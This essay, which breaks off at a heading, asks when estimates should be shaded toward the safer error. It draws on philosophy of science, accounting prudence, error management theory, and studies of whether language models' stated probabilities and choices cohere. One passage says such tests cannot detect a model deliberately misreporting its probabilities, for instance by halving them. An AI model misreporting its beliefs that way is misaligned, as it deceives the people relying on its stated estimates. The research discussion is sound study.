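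Douglas replied to this kind of defence in a later book, which Betz quotes. She argued that a scientist who states an uncertainty must still judge whether the statement is accurate enough, and that deciding any remaining error is unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as "coal burns", a statement whose inductive risk worries nobody.

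Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, find this defence unconvincing, although they think there are political reasons for scientists to hedge what they tell the public. One difficulty is that a claim can become useless before it is hedged enough to be certain. The engineer can be almost sure that the crane's capacity is between 5 and 15 tonnes, but an operator with a 9-tonne load still doesn't know whether the crane can lift it. Betz is also arguing against the trend in philosophy of science. Stamenkovic (2024) observes that philosophers of science have in recent decades given values from outside science more and more influence over every phase of research.

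Real studies involve far more choices than one doubtful test, and nobody can work through every alternative. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the resources to identify and express all their uncertainties, but he thinks they should come as close as they can to the ideal of value-free advice. One can reject shading without holding scientists to that ideal. The engineer can report a probability of 0.84 that is itself open to doubt, as long as she chose it because it fits the evidence. Douglas shows that she can't make every choice on the evidence alone. This is a good reason to tell readers which choices she made, but it does little to justify leaning toward safety in all of them without saying so.

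### Can attitudes to error shape belief itself?

Some philosophers think that a person's attitude to the two kinds of error can affect what it is rational for them to believe. Babic (2019), in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, develops a version of this idea for credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Here the errors are inaccurate credences, and a scoring rule sets the penalty for them. Babic allows practical reasons for choosing a rule that penalizes one kind of error more than the other. A weather forecaster, for instance, can reasonably care more about missing a nearby tornado than about raising a false alarm.

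One of Babic's example rules penalizes a credence p in a hypothesis by (1 − p)³ if the hypothesis is true and by p²(3 − 2p)/2 if it is false. The penalty is 1 for someone who is certain that there is no tornado when there is one, and 0.5 for someone who is certain that there is a tornado when there isn't.

This looks like an invitation to shade, but it isn't one. Suppose the forecaster's sincere credence is b and she considers adopting p instead. Her expected penalty is

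b(1 − p)³ + (1 − b)p²(3 − 2p)/2.

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to p is 3(1 − p)(p − b), which is negative when p is below b and positive when p is above b, so the expected penalty is lowest when p equals b. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. Under such a rule, the two errors can be penalized unequally, and people still do best by reporting what they believe. Under the linear and LINEX costs, however, the engineer does better by reporting something other than her mean. Babic accordingly gives attitudes to risk no direct role in choosing what to believe in light of evidence.

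Unequal penalties for error can have a more direct role when someone has no evidence yet and needs a starting credence, or prior. Babic proposes that a person who wants to run as little risk of inaccuracy as possible should start at the credence that carries the same penalty whether the hypothesis is true or false. That credence is 0.5 under a symmetric rule and about 0.42 under the lopsided rule, with both penalties at about 0.19 in the lopsided case.

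Surprisingly, a forecaster with the lopsided rule starts out less confident that there is a tornado, even though she dreads missing one. At a credence of 0.5, the rule gives a penalty of 0.25 if there is no tornado and only 0.125 if there is, so she has to lower her credence to make the two penalties equal. If the hypothesis were that the crane will tip, the same rule would make the engineer start out slightly more optimistic about the crane. So Babic's theory lets attitudes to error influence belief, but it doesn't support moving beliefs toward the safe side.

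The prior's influence also fades as evidence comes in. If the forecaster sees evidence that is 20 times as likely with a tornado as without one, a prior of 0.5 rises to 0.95 and a prior of 0.42 rises to 0.94.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, goes further and argues that, for many bodies of evidence, people can rationally hold a wide range of credences because their attitudes to epistemic risk differ. If so, evidence narrows the probabilities without settling them, and an engineer should tell her readers what prior she started from. That would still not make 8.72 tonnes her best estimate when her own distribution has a mean of 10. (How far people actually manage to keep belief and caution apart is a matter for experiments.)

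### When the reader will use only one number

The separation argument also assumes that users can and will use a distribution, and the best arguments for shading are objections to that assumption. Many readers skip the error bars and act on the headline figure. Some forms have room for only one number. And sometimes the estimator can't reach the decision-maker before the decision is due.

A labelled bound might meet all of these objections. It is a deliberately low figure given with a statement of how low it is meant to be, such as "8.72 tonnes, with a 90 percent chance that the true capacity is higher". For a quantity that people fear, such as cancer risk, the bound would be high, like the upper-bound estimates some regulators publish.

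A labelled bound works well for readers who ignore error bars. A headline figure of 8.72 tonnes, labelled as the 10th percentile, protects a careless manager with nine-to-one costs exactly as well as a shaded estimate would. Careful readers can do better if the engineer also reports a mean of 10 tonnes and a bell-curve distribution. The gap of 1.28 tonnes between the mean and the 10th percentile implies a standard deviation of 1 tonne. From these figures, the railway site can work out its own bound of 7.67 tonnes, and the museum can work out that thieves have an 84 percent chance of lifting its bronze.

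Some philosophers have also suggested that decision-makers may ignore nuanced advice or make worse decisions because of it. Betz notes that two of them, Carl Cranor and Kevin Elliott, offer no detailed evidence for this, though he thinks the possibility deserves investigation. If they are right, that is a reason to put a usable number first, but not to leave off the label.

Forms that accept only one number are more of a problem. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists must report their results. An adviser who must fit an uncertain finding into a fixed format can't always pass on everything she knows, and what she leaves out may matter more to some users than to others.

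The simplest remedy is to relabel the box on the form. If the label is "90 percent load limit", 8.72 tonnes is the right answer and misleads nobody. The same is true if everyone in a trade knows that "capacity" means the 10th percentile.

If the box is labelled "estimated capacity" and nobody can change the label, the engineer should find out how the number will be used. The site's software may treat it as the tipping load and allow 85 percent of it. An entry of 10 tonnes would then produce a limit of 8.5 tonnes, which already includes a margin. A shaded entry of 8.72 tonnes would add a second margin and lower the limit to 7.41 tonnes. If the software applies no margin, and the only reader is a manager who will lift anything up to the stated figure and whose losses from each kind of error are known, a shaded entry does minimize the expected loss. But this justification depends on nobody else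 shading the figure or reusing it elsewhere, and people often copy numbers out of forms.

When there is no time to consult the person who decides, the engineer has to guess how bad each kind of error would be for them. She can usually still label her caution as caution, since that takes only a few words. If an operator radios to ask whether the crane can take 9 tonnes, she can say, "Probably, but not safely enough. Don't lift it." That makes the decision for him, which Jeffrey's view allows, and still describes the crane honestly. Saying "It can only lift 8.7" would also stop the lift, but the operator might remember the figure and use it the next day for a different job.

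### Prudence in accounting

Company accounts are a practical test of the separation argument, because investors, lenders and regulators all use the same figures for different purposes. Accountants have traditionally valued prudence, or conservatism, which many of them take as a reason to report good news more slowly than bad. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes international accounting standards, removed prudence from its guiding principles in 2010 and restored it in 2018. The background document to the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2022) gives the Board's reasons for both decisions.

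In 2010 the Board concluded that prudence was inconsistent with neutrality, the requirement that accounts not be slanted to make readers respond favourably or unfavourably. Some respondents objected that a bias could make information more relevant to certain users, and that conservative figures could offset managers' optimism. The Board replied that telling people to be prudent is likely to produce a bias, and that understating assets in one period often leads to overstated performance later. Suppose a company holds goods with an unbiased value of 100 but reports them at 80. Its profit is 20 lower this year and 20 higher next year, when it sells the goods for 100, and managers may take credit for an improvement that never happened.

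After the Board removed the word "prudence", people kept using it without saying what they meant, and some complained that accounts under the Board's standards had become imprudent. In 2014 IASB staff recommended restoring prudence as caution in one direction, to ensure that assets and income are not overstated and that liabilities and expenses are not understated. The Board's final explanation in 2018 was that caution works both ways, so that companies neither overstate nor understate their assets and liabilities.

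The Board distinguished this "cautious prudence" from "asymmetric prudence", which systematically treats losses differently from gains, for example by requiring stronger evidence for an asset than for a liability. It thought cautious prudence would help to counter managers' natural optimism. Such a correction brings an estimate closer to what the evidence supports. If an engineer's past ratings averaged half a tonne too high, subtracting half a tonne from the next one would improve her best estimate, whatever the consequences of error, and she would be shading it only if she subtracted more than that.

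Supporters of asymmetric prudence argued that investors care more about losses than gains, and that lower reported profits would limit managers' pay and the dividends that today's shareholders receive at the expense of future ones. The Board declined to make it a general principle, partly because it might let companies value an asset below an unbiased estimate. The Board said such a value could not be relevant or represent the asset faithfully. It also pointed out that reported profit is only one factor in setting pay and dividends, so the people who set them can exercise caution at that stage. On a related question, the Board had refused to design the balance sheet around the needs of lenders and regulators if this might harm other readers. Jeffrey had objected similarly to judging the vaccine by the doctor's needs alone.

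These documents record the Board's reasoning and the views of the people it consulted, but they don't measure whether investors made better decisions with neutral figures. They are therefore better evidence that an institution can work with the separation than that the separation is beneficial. The separation was also incomplete, because the Board accepted that individual standards could treat gains and losses unequally when this gave readers the most relevant and faithful information. For instance, one existing standard sets a different threshold for recognising a possible liability, such as a lawsuit a company might lose, than for recognising a possible asset, such as a lawsuit it might win. Such a threshold determines when an item enters the accounts, and a company can apply it without biasing its estimate of the item's value.

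## Biased belief and cautious choice in people and language models

In the cases so far, one person has usually made the estimate and another has acted on it, so a deliberately low estimate could mislead the second person. But often the same person, animal or computer program does both. It can then guard against the worse error either by holding a distorted belief or by holding an accurate one and following a cautious rule. Psychologists and biologists have debated which one evolution produced and whether a distorted belief could ever be the better design.

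### Snakes and sticks

The best-known argument for distorted belief is error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000. Haselton and Nettle (2006) developed it into a general account of human bias in *The Paranoid Optimist*. They argued that if one kind of error regularly harmed our ancestors more than the opposite kind, natural selection should have favoured minds that lean toward the less harmful error.

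Haselton and Buss first applied the idea to courtship. They argued that men overestimate women's sexual interest because a missed chance to reproduce was worse for ancestral men than a rejection. In their studies, men and women agreed closely on which signals showed more interest (correlations above 0.90), but men rated the overall level of interest higher. People can therefore rank things accurately and still consistently overestimate or underestimate all of them.

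Haselton and Nettle illustrate the theory with an animal that sees a long, thin shape in the grass. One such shape in ten is a snake and the rest are sticks. Running from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy, and ignoring a snake costs up to 50. They state the best rule as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this shape if it is a snake, divided by the probability of seeing it if it is a stick. If correct choices cost nothing, the animal should run when the ratio is above

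(0.9/0.1) × (1/cost of ignoring a snake).

When ignoring a snake is 50 times as bad as running from a stick, the likelihood-ratio threshold is 0.18, so the animal should run even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like that. Since sticks are also nine times as common, the chance that the shape is a snake is then only about 2 percent, close to the probability threshold for running, 1/(1 + 50).

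The animal in this calculation can know that the shape is almost certainly a stick. Haselton and Nettle still describe it as adopting the belief that there is a snake, because they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, someone who fastens a seat belt believes they are about to crash, even if they think a crash is unlikely.

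### When an accurate belief is enough

McKay and Efferson object that this definition conflates cognitive bias, which distorts belief, with behavioural bias, a tendency to make one type of error more often than the other. Ordinary decision theory already implies that unequal costs give everyone a reason for behavioural bias. Error management theory therefore adds little unless it includes the further claim that selection favoured cognitive bias as a means of producing behavioural bias.

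To show how little belief cautious behaviour requires, they work out the weakest belief that would produce it. Let z be the cost of the worse error divided by the cost of the milder one, and p the person's probability that they are in the situation where the worse error is possible. For someone who always picks the option with the lower expected cost, the weakest such belief is the action threshold, 1/(1 + z). Real choices are noisier, so McKay and Efferson assume that people pick the better option more reliably the bigger its advantage. A person then guards against the worse error in more than a share C of cases if

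p > [1/(1 + z)] × [1 + ln(C/(1 − C))/s],

where s measures how strongly their choices respond to payoffs. The table uses the values that McKay and Efferson plot, C = 0.9 and s = 3.

| Cost of the worse error, relative to the milder one | Belief needed by a perfect chooser | Belief needed by a noisy chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 2 times | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 5 times | 0.17 | 0.29 |
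| 10 times | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 20 times | 0.05 | 0.08 |

For the noisy chooser, raising the ratio of error costs from 1:1 to 5:1 lowers the necessary belief by 58 percentage points, and raising it from 5:1 to 20:1 lowers the belief by only another 21. A modest difference in costs can therefore change behaviour a great deal while beliefs stay accurate.

In one of their examples, an imaginary George Clooney approaches women in bars. Suppose he minds a missed opportunity so much more than a slap that he will approach a woman if he has at least a 1 percent chance of success. If he knows that 2 percent of women would welcome him, he will approach every woman he meets and be wrong 98 percent of the time. His estimate of his chances is exactly right, though an observer might conclude from his behavior that he greatly overestimates his charm.

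As with the two crane operators who refused the same load, the observer can't infer Clooney's belief from his behaviour. At least three things could explain his approaches. He might think success is likely, he might think missing an opportunity is very bad, or he might be unusually sure that he is in a setting where one error is worse than the other (on the red carpet, a public slap might hurt as much as a missed opportunity). Any combination of the three could also explain them, including one where he is too pessimistic about his chances but cares enough about missed opportunities to approach anyway.

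Such offsetting may be common. In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza discuss the puzzle that people are both overconfident, which prompts them to act, and loss-averse (they tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain), which holds them back. A person with both traits could make sensible choices based on a mistaken belief.

### Designing a test that reveals belief

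An experimenter can make both kinds of error equally bad and see whether the bias remains. McKay and Efferson discuss a study by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett that did this in a computer foraging game, where people predicted whether the next spot would contain food. People tended to expect finds to come in streaks. But the finds were as random as coin tosses, so every way of guessing earned the same on average. Someone who knew this could still have predicted streaks without earning less.

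In a better test, acting on the false belief loses money on average. McKay and Efferson suggest telling people that a sequence contains exactly 50 hits and 50 misses in random order. After two hits, the chance of another is 48/98, slightly below one half, so a player with accurate beliefs bets on a miss, and a player who bets on a hit because of the false belief has lower expected winnings.

Another approach is to show different people the same evidence. In a 1982 study by Antonia Abbey, hidden observers watched a man and a woman talk, and the male observers saw more sexual intent in the woman than the female observers did. The two groups can't both have been right, and McKay and Efferson think this suggests a cognitive bias. But they add that men and women might have arrived with different expectations, each justified by their own experience. The study is therefore stronger evidence of bias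 than a record of who approaches whom in bars, but it isn't conclusive.

### Why a biased belief might be the cheaper mechanism

If accurate beliefs plus a cautious rule can do everything a biased belief can, there seems to be no reason for selection to favour the bias. McKay and Efferson conclude that error management theory must also assume that something prevented accurate beliefs from evolving. Their example is an approaching sound. It is safer to expect the object too early than too late, but it is better still to know when it will arrive and move out of the way early. Expecting it too early is the better design only for a listener who can't estimate the arrival time accurately.

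Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) suggest in *The evolution of error* why animals might have evolved biased beliefs rather than a cautious rule. To follow a cautious rule, an animal has to track how likely and how harmful each error is, and combine these when it decides. A bias could be faster and take fewer resources for a brain to build or run. It might also have needed only a small change to existing circuits. Selection works by small improvements, so it could have produced a bias even if accurate beliefs would have been better, because the intermediate steps toward accurate beliefs would have left animals worse off.

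In the snake example, suppose one animal judges the odds correctly and runs when the chance of a snake is above 1 in 51. A second animal multiplies the true odds of a snake by 50 and runs whenever a snake then seems more likely than a stick. Both run from exactly the same shapes, but the second never has to weigh how bad each mistake would be, because its distorted belief already accounts for that.

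Something similar may apply to an animal's view of its own strength. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals who may fight over a resource, each with a "capability" that determines who would win. Unlike in the crane's case, underestimating can be the worse error, because an individual that underrates itself gives up prizes it could have won. According to Johnson and colleagues, overconfidence is stable in this model when the prize is large enough compared with the cost of fighting and each side is unsure how strong the other is. They add that the overconfident individuals behave exactly like fully informed, rational ones who adjust every decision for risk. The model therefore supports the claim that bias can reduce the need for information, but it doesn't show that biased animals make better choices than well-informed ones.

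Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues are more sceptical in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (2013), published in the same journal issue as Johnson and colleagues' paper. They argue that explanations based on the benefits of overestimating one's chances in a fight, or of deceiving oneself to deceive others, still lack crucial parts. They accept that cognitive biases can be optimal, unlike outcome biases. But only the individual experiences a cognitive bias, which makes it hard to build theories about it or gather evidence. They suggest that biologists may have to study how constraints on cognition evolved, along with the mechanisms that impose them.

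This demand seems right. Johnson and colleagues list reasons why a bias might have been easier to evolve, but a plausible list of obstacles isn't evidence that any of them operated in a particular case. McKay and Efferson also see a tension with the common view in evolutionary psychology that the mind consists of many specialised parts. If each part evolved independently, selection should have been able to make each one accurate, unless accurate inference takes too much neural machinery.

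Even where a bias takes fewer resources than accuracy, it can cause mistakes when conditions change or when the same belief guides another decision. Suppose both animals move to a region where the snakes are harmless and ignoring one is no worse than running from a stick. The accurate animal can raise its threshold for running to a 50 percent chance of a snake. The biased one still runs from a shape with a 10 percent chance of being a snake, although the expected loss from running is nine times that from staying put. It would also badly overestimate the number of snakes if it used the same belief to decide where to nest. Haselton and Nettle point out that people are quick to fear snakes and spiders but not electrical outlets, which now do more harm, and Johnson and colleagues accept that biases suited to the past can be damaging today.

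None of this gives an engineer much reason to distort her beliefs about a crane. She has time, paper and a computer, so the limits that might justify a bias in an animal hardly apply to her. The consequences of her errors can also change from one site to the next.

### An experiment with unequal stakes

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate the effect of present costs from that of an inherited bias. In 20 sessions at the University of Zurich, 670 people played a guessing game. In each round, a die roll set the hidden state to red with probability 1/3 or blue with probability 2/3. Each player saw a private signal that was right 60 percent of the time, then guessed the colour.

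With equal costs, players won 3 Swiss francs for a correct guess and lost 3 for a wrong one. With unequal costs, they won or lost 6 francs if the state was red and 3 if it was blue. Wrongly guessing blue then left a player 12 francs worse off than guessing correctly, compared with 6 francs for wrongly guessing red.

Doubling one cost raised the share of red guesses from 16.9 to 58.8 percent. People made more mistakes in the common blue state and fewer in the rare red state, where mistakes cost more.

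Players with accurate beliefs would change their guesses by about this much. A red signal raises the probability of red from 33 to 43 percent, and a blue signal lowers it to 25 percent. With equal costs, the threshold for guessing red is 50 percent, so a player who relies on the signal and wants the highest expected payoff should always guess blue. With unequal costs, the threshold falls to 33 percent, so the player should guess red after every red signal, or about 47 percent of the time. The players guessed red somewhat more often than predicted in both conditions, but the increase between conditions was close to the prediction. The main results concern guesses, not stated probabilities, so some distortion of belief remains possible, but it isn't needed to explain most of the effect.

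The researchers also tried to trigger a bias directly. Some psychologists think people evolved to suspect hidden agents behind events because overlooking an enemy was worse than imagining one. In half of the treatments, players therefore read "we will reward you" or "we will punish you" in the instructions for the red state, while the other treatments described income rising or falling. The stakes were the same, so extra red guesses would have pointed to a bias, but the wording had no detectable effect.

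Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that people might have such a bias even if a few words on a screen aren't enough to activate it. Their model suggests that the bias could also have been active but too weak to matter. In the model, players think their signals are right with probability q, but a bias makes them misread some blue signals as red, which adds α to the chance of seeing red when the state is blue. Their beliefs then move away from the truth, on average, only while the probability they assign to red is below α/(2q − 1). If players think signals are 60 percent reliable and α is at least 0.2, this always happens. If they think signals are 90 percent reliable and α is 0.1, it happens only below 1/8, and above that their beliefs move back toward the truth on average. A weak bias can therefore keep people from becoming certain of the truth without leading them far from it.

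In some treatments, players could also see earlier guesses. This had no reliable effect on the average number of red guesses, but when costs were unequal it made the groups more uniform, and some settled on the wrong colour. A group can therefore share a costly habit even if nobody in it reasons badly.

### Language models whose beliefs move with the stakes

Language models are easier to test than people because a researcher can ask a model the same question repeatedly without earlier answers affecting later ones. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) used this to look for the distortion that behaviour alone can't reveal. They tested six small models, three from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5. A model's "belief" here means the probability it states.

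The researchers took 10 cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as medicine, finance and equipment failure, and described each case in ordinary prose. In one case, the question was whether a student who had passed none of their courses would drop out. The model first gave a probability from this evidence alone, and the researchers averaged five answers. In a new conversation, they then gave it the same evidence along with a decision and its payoffs. Needless academic support might carry a penalty of 100, for instance, and failing to help a student who then drops out might carry a penalty of 1,000. The model had to state its probability again and choose.

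For each case, only the payoffs and their wording varied. The researchers combined each of the 200 cases with five pairs of costs, with ratios from 10:1 to 1:10, and eight ways of describing them. They included each combination twice, which produced 16,000 decision prompts. They ran the full set three times: once asking for an immediate answer, once asking for step-by-step reasoning first, and once showing the model a worked example.

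Since the evidence never changed, the probabilities should have stayed the same. A model's answers vary a little anyway, so Yamin and colleagues measured this noise and removed it from the results. When the models answered immediately, their stated probabilities still moved by 0.16 to 0.24, depending on the model. With reasoning or a worked example, the range was 0.10 to 0.27. A shift of 0.2 would turn a 40 percent chance of dropping out into 20 or 60 percent. The researchers report the size of these shifts but not their direction, so we can't tell whether the models leaned toward the safer error.

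The models also had trouble with the decision rule. When they answered immediately, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply, compared with the half expected from tossing a coin. Reasoning before answering reduced the rate of contradictions to between 5 and 8 percent for three of the larger models, but the other three still erred on 15 to 50 percent of cases with reasoning or a worked example.

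Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples that paired a model's own original probability with the choice that followed from it. After training on short answers, the shifts in probability fell to between 0.02 and 0.12, and every model contradicted itself less often. Training on written-out calculations worked best for the decision rule. Three of the larger models then contradicted themselves in fewer than 2 percent of cases when the payoffs came in a familiar form. With payoff structures left out of the training, however, three models did worse than their untrained versions had when simply asked to reason.

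The two skills also transferred differently. When the payoffs came in an unfamiliar form, the models applied the costs less well but kept their probabilities almost as steady as before. When the subject was new, such as medicine for a model trained only on other fields, their probabilities became less steady but they applied the costs almost as well. This suggests that keeping a belief steady and acting on it properly are partly separate abilities, at least in these models, and that a developer has to check both.

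In a further test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in half of the cases. In those cases, the right response was to state a probability, say what was missing and decline to choose. When answering immediately, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. After training on short answers, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85 percent of cases and the others in at least 93 percent.

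All these results measure coherence, not accuracy. A model that put the chance of an event at 90 percent when it was really 10 percent would get a perfect score if it kept to that estimate and acted on it. The training wasn't designed to correct the probabilities either, since its targets were the models' own first answers.

Larger models seem to be more coherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks, asking for a probability and a decision in separate conversations. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model was using, its decision wouldn't further help predict whether the patient was ill. In a statistical test, the decision did add information for every model on every task, though usually a modest amount. Including it reduced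 prediction error by about 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 percent for Llama 4.

That study didn't vary the payoffs, so it leaves open whether higher stakes would shift a large model's probabilities. It also mentions related work by Pal and colleagues, who tested whether models bet in the direction their beliefs imply. According to the title of their paper, the models' confidence and actions don't align.

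A second test in the medical study checked whether a model's choices change in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. According to the study, passing both tests wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting. A model that halved every probability before stating it could still pass, because the stated figures would contain all the information in the original ones and would rise and fall with them. To detect the halving, someone would have to compare the stated figures with what happened to the patients. If the original probabilities were well calibrated, about 40 percent of the patients given a 20 percent chance of illness would turn out to be ill.

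## When a low estimate of a capability is the safer one

If the site manager will see only one number, and the engineer knows what his errors would cost, she may serve him best by reporting a low one. This works for the crane because of several facts about the building site. Underrating a capability is reliably the safer error only when:

- people who hold back have something safe to do instead
- the estimate serves one known decision
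- someone can find out later that the estimate was too low
- whoever lowers the estimate doesn't profit from lowering it
- people rely on the capability and have no reason to fear it

### When holding back is the dangerous choice

The crane operator needed a 0.9 chance of success because a wrong lift did 9 units of harm and a wrong refusal only 1, since the site could hire a bigger crane. Refusing can do much more harm when a boat is sinking and only one rescue helicopter is near enough to help. If the crew set off and the helicopter can't make the trip, the harm is again 9 units. If they stay behind when it could have made the trip, the people on the boat drown, and the harm is 20 units. The crew should fly if the chance of success is above 9/(9 + 20), or about 0.31, so they should sometimes go even when they will probably fail.

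Suppose tests show that the farthest distance from which the helicopter can return follows a bell curve with a mean of 300 km and a standard deviation of 30 km. The table shows how the farthest trip worth attempting changes with the harm done by staying behind when the helicopter could have made the trip and returned.

| Cost of wrongly holding back (wrongly relying costs 9) | Rely only above | Farthest trip worth attempting |
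|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 262 km |
| 3 | 0.75 | 280 km |
| 9 | 0.50 | 300 km |
| 20 | 0.31 | 315 km |

When holding back carries a loss of 20, the limit is longer than the best estimate of the helicopter's range. Anyone who wanted to build caution into the range figure would have to raise it above the best estimate, even though everyone relies on the helicopter rather than fearing it.

Much smaller changes can also reverse a decision. The crane operator refused the 9-tonne load because the lift had only a 0.84 chance of success. If the loss from a wrong refusal had been more than about 1.7 units instead of 1, he should have lifted it.

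The fallback may also be uncertain. Suppose the load has to go up today, and the only alternative is an older crane with a 0.80 chance of lifting it and equally bad consequences if it tips. The operator should use the first crane, although its 0.84 chance is below the 0.9 standard. If he applies that standard only to the first crane, he will use the worse one.

A low figure that suits one decision can be harmful in another. Suppose the helicopter usually carries supplies to oil rigs, and a boat can make the delivery the next day if the helicopter can't. Overestimating the range is then nine times as harmful as underestimating it, and the operator's handbook correctly gives 262 km as the limit. One night a boat is sinking 290 km out, and a duty officer keeps the helicopter on the ground because the distance is over the limit. But the helicopter had a 63 percent chance of making the trip, so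 the expected loss was 12.6 units from staying and only 3.3 from flying. The handbook's author had set the limit for supply flights and didn't foresee a rescue.

### Low estimates that protect themselves

People usually stop using things that seem unreliable, and then learn nothing more about them. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Someone burned by a hot stove may avoid all stoves, including cold ones, and never discover that most are harmless.

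Suppose a company tries each new system three times and drops any that fails even once. A system that truly succeeds 80 percent of the time passes all three trials with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, so the company drops 49 percent of these systems. On average, the dropped systems succeeded in only 59 percent of their trials, and their records never improve because the company doesn't use them again.

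Overrated systems are usually found out through use. One in eight of the systems that succeed only half the time will pass the three trials, but after three more uses only one in eight of those will still have a clean record. The company therefore soon learns which accepted systems are bad, but it never learns which rejected systems were good, because no one uses them. A longer trial would reduce both kinds of error. If the company ran six trials and dropped a system after two failures, it would lose 34 percent of the good systems instead of 49 percent, and accept 11 percent of the bad ones instead of 12.5 percent.

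*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that a low estimate persists even if it only makes people try the option less often, without giving it up completely. In an adapted version of Denrell's numerical example, a crane can lift 10 tonnes, and each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 tonne. An engineer tests the crane twice. If the average is above 10 tonnes, she tests it ten more times, and if it is below, only once more.

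- If the first two tests average 11 tonnes, the ten later tests dilute the error, and the expected final average is 10.17.
- If they average 9 tonnes, one later test dilutes it much less, and the expected final average is 9.33.

High and low starts are equally likely, so the final estimate is 0.14 tonnes too low on average, and it is too low 59 percent of the time. Denrell proved that the average is biased downward whenever people collect more data after better early results, whatever the distribution. If they collect more after worse results, it is biased upward. An engineer who retests only the disappointing cranes will therefore tend to overrate cranes.

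Better statistics only partly solve the problem. Denrell also considered learners who start from a correct prior and update it perfectly, allowing for the amount of data. Their beliefs are right on average, but if the distributions are normal and better early results lead to more data, more than half of these learners still end up below the prior mean. Occasionally retrying rejected options is a more direct remedy. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), a paper on software that improves itself by trial and error, derives a formula in which the chance of permanently losing a good option falls in proportion to how often rejected options are retried.

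This is a reason to check low estimates, but it doesn't show that high ones are better. People may discover that a crane is overrated only when it tips over. An underrated crane does its harm gradually, through needless refusals. By the operator's weighting, nine of these are as bad as one tipped crane, and a busy site could reach nine in a month. The safest course is to start with a low rating and schedule tests that could raise it. The US crane rules permit loads above the rating in tests, where the operator can keep people clear and a failure would do far less harm than it would over a busy site.

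### How often a margin should prove too small

A safety margin that has never failed may be too wide. Cotton-Barratt argues that people choosing a point on a scale should pick one that could turn out to be wrong in either direction. If a margin is so wide that it can't be too small, narrowing it slightly saves something every time and adds almost no risk. It makes sense to keep narrowing it until the next cut would add as much expected loss as it saves, and at that point some risk of failure remains.

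In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, missing a train is as bad as waiting 100 minutes at the station. A traveller who allows 3 minutes to spare misses 15 percent of trains, one who allows 7 minutes misses 2 percent, and one who allows 15 minutes misses 0.1 percent. If we count the spare minutes plus 100 for each missed train, these travellers lose an average of 18, 9 and 15.1 minutes per trip. Allowing 7 minutes is the best of the three choices, even though it leads to more missed trains than allowing 15, which loses about six more minutes per trip on average.

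Later tests can help show whether deliberately low estimates were set too low. If an engineer reports the 10th percentile of her estimate for every crane, about one crane in ten should turn out weaker than its reported figure. If tests of 50 cranes find none weaker, either she got a result with only about a 0.5 percent chance, or she set her estimates lower than her stated costs of error justify.

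Cotton-Barratt gives several limits to the principle. It doesn't require the two kinds of error to be equally common, so someone going to a job interview should still take an early train. It doesn't apply when the best choice is at the end of the scale, as with armed robberies, where the ideal number is zero. A short record is also weak evidence, because a traveller who always allows the ideal 7 minutes has a 67 percent chance of catching all of the next 20 trains.

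The record is even less useful when a single failure would do irreversible harm. Suppose a dropped load would kill someone, and the right margin leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance of this on each lift. Over 10,000 lifts, there is a 90 percent chance that nothing goes wrong. We should then expect a clean record from a well-set margin as well as from an overcautious one, and it would be absurd to wait for a failure to find out which we have. The argument for accepting some risk still holds, since the only way to remove it entirely is never to lift anything. But people have to check for excessive caution in other ways, such as by loading spare parts until they break.

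### Who gains from a low figure

A crane-hire firm could profit by underrating its small cranes, because customers would then rent bigger ones at a higher price. The firm could truthfully say that tipping is worse than hiring too large a crane. Its customers could not easily tell how much of the underrating was for their safety.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, discuss this difficulty for systems that make decisions about people. One example is a lender so intent on avoiding defaults that it turns away many people who would have repaid. The lender relies on applicants' ability to repay, but acts as if it were lower than it is. This may be reasonable for some loans, but they suggest that society might benefit from more risk-taking on education loans, because other people gain when someone gets an education.

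Suppose a default costs the lender 9 units and turning away a good borrower costs it 1 unit in lost profit. It will lend only if the chance of repayment is above 90 percent. If a wrong refusal also costs the borrower and others 4 units, the total cost of that error is 5 units, and the threshold should be 9/(9 + 5), or about 64 percent. The lender then refuses loans that would have been worth making to everyone whose chance of repaying is between 64 and 90 percent, even though it weighed its own costs correctly.

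Cofone and Strandburg don't treat unequal error rates as proof of self-interest. They accept that criminal courts should free the guilty more often than they convict the innocent, and that a food-aid office should prefer helping a family that doesn't need it to refusing one that does. They propose that organisations disclose how often they make each kind of error and justify any large imbalance. That seems a fair demand of anyone who deliberately shifts an estimate. The firm's engineer could meet it by publishing the tipping load, the deduction and the costs behind it, so that customers could check whether the deduction was in their interest.

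### The missile gap

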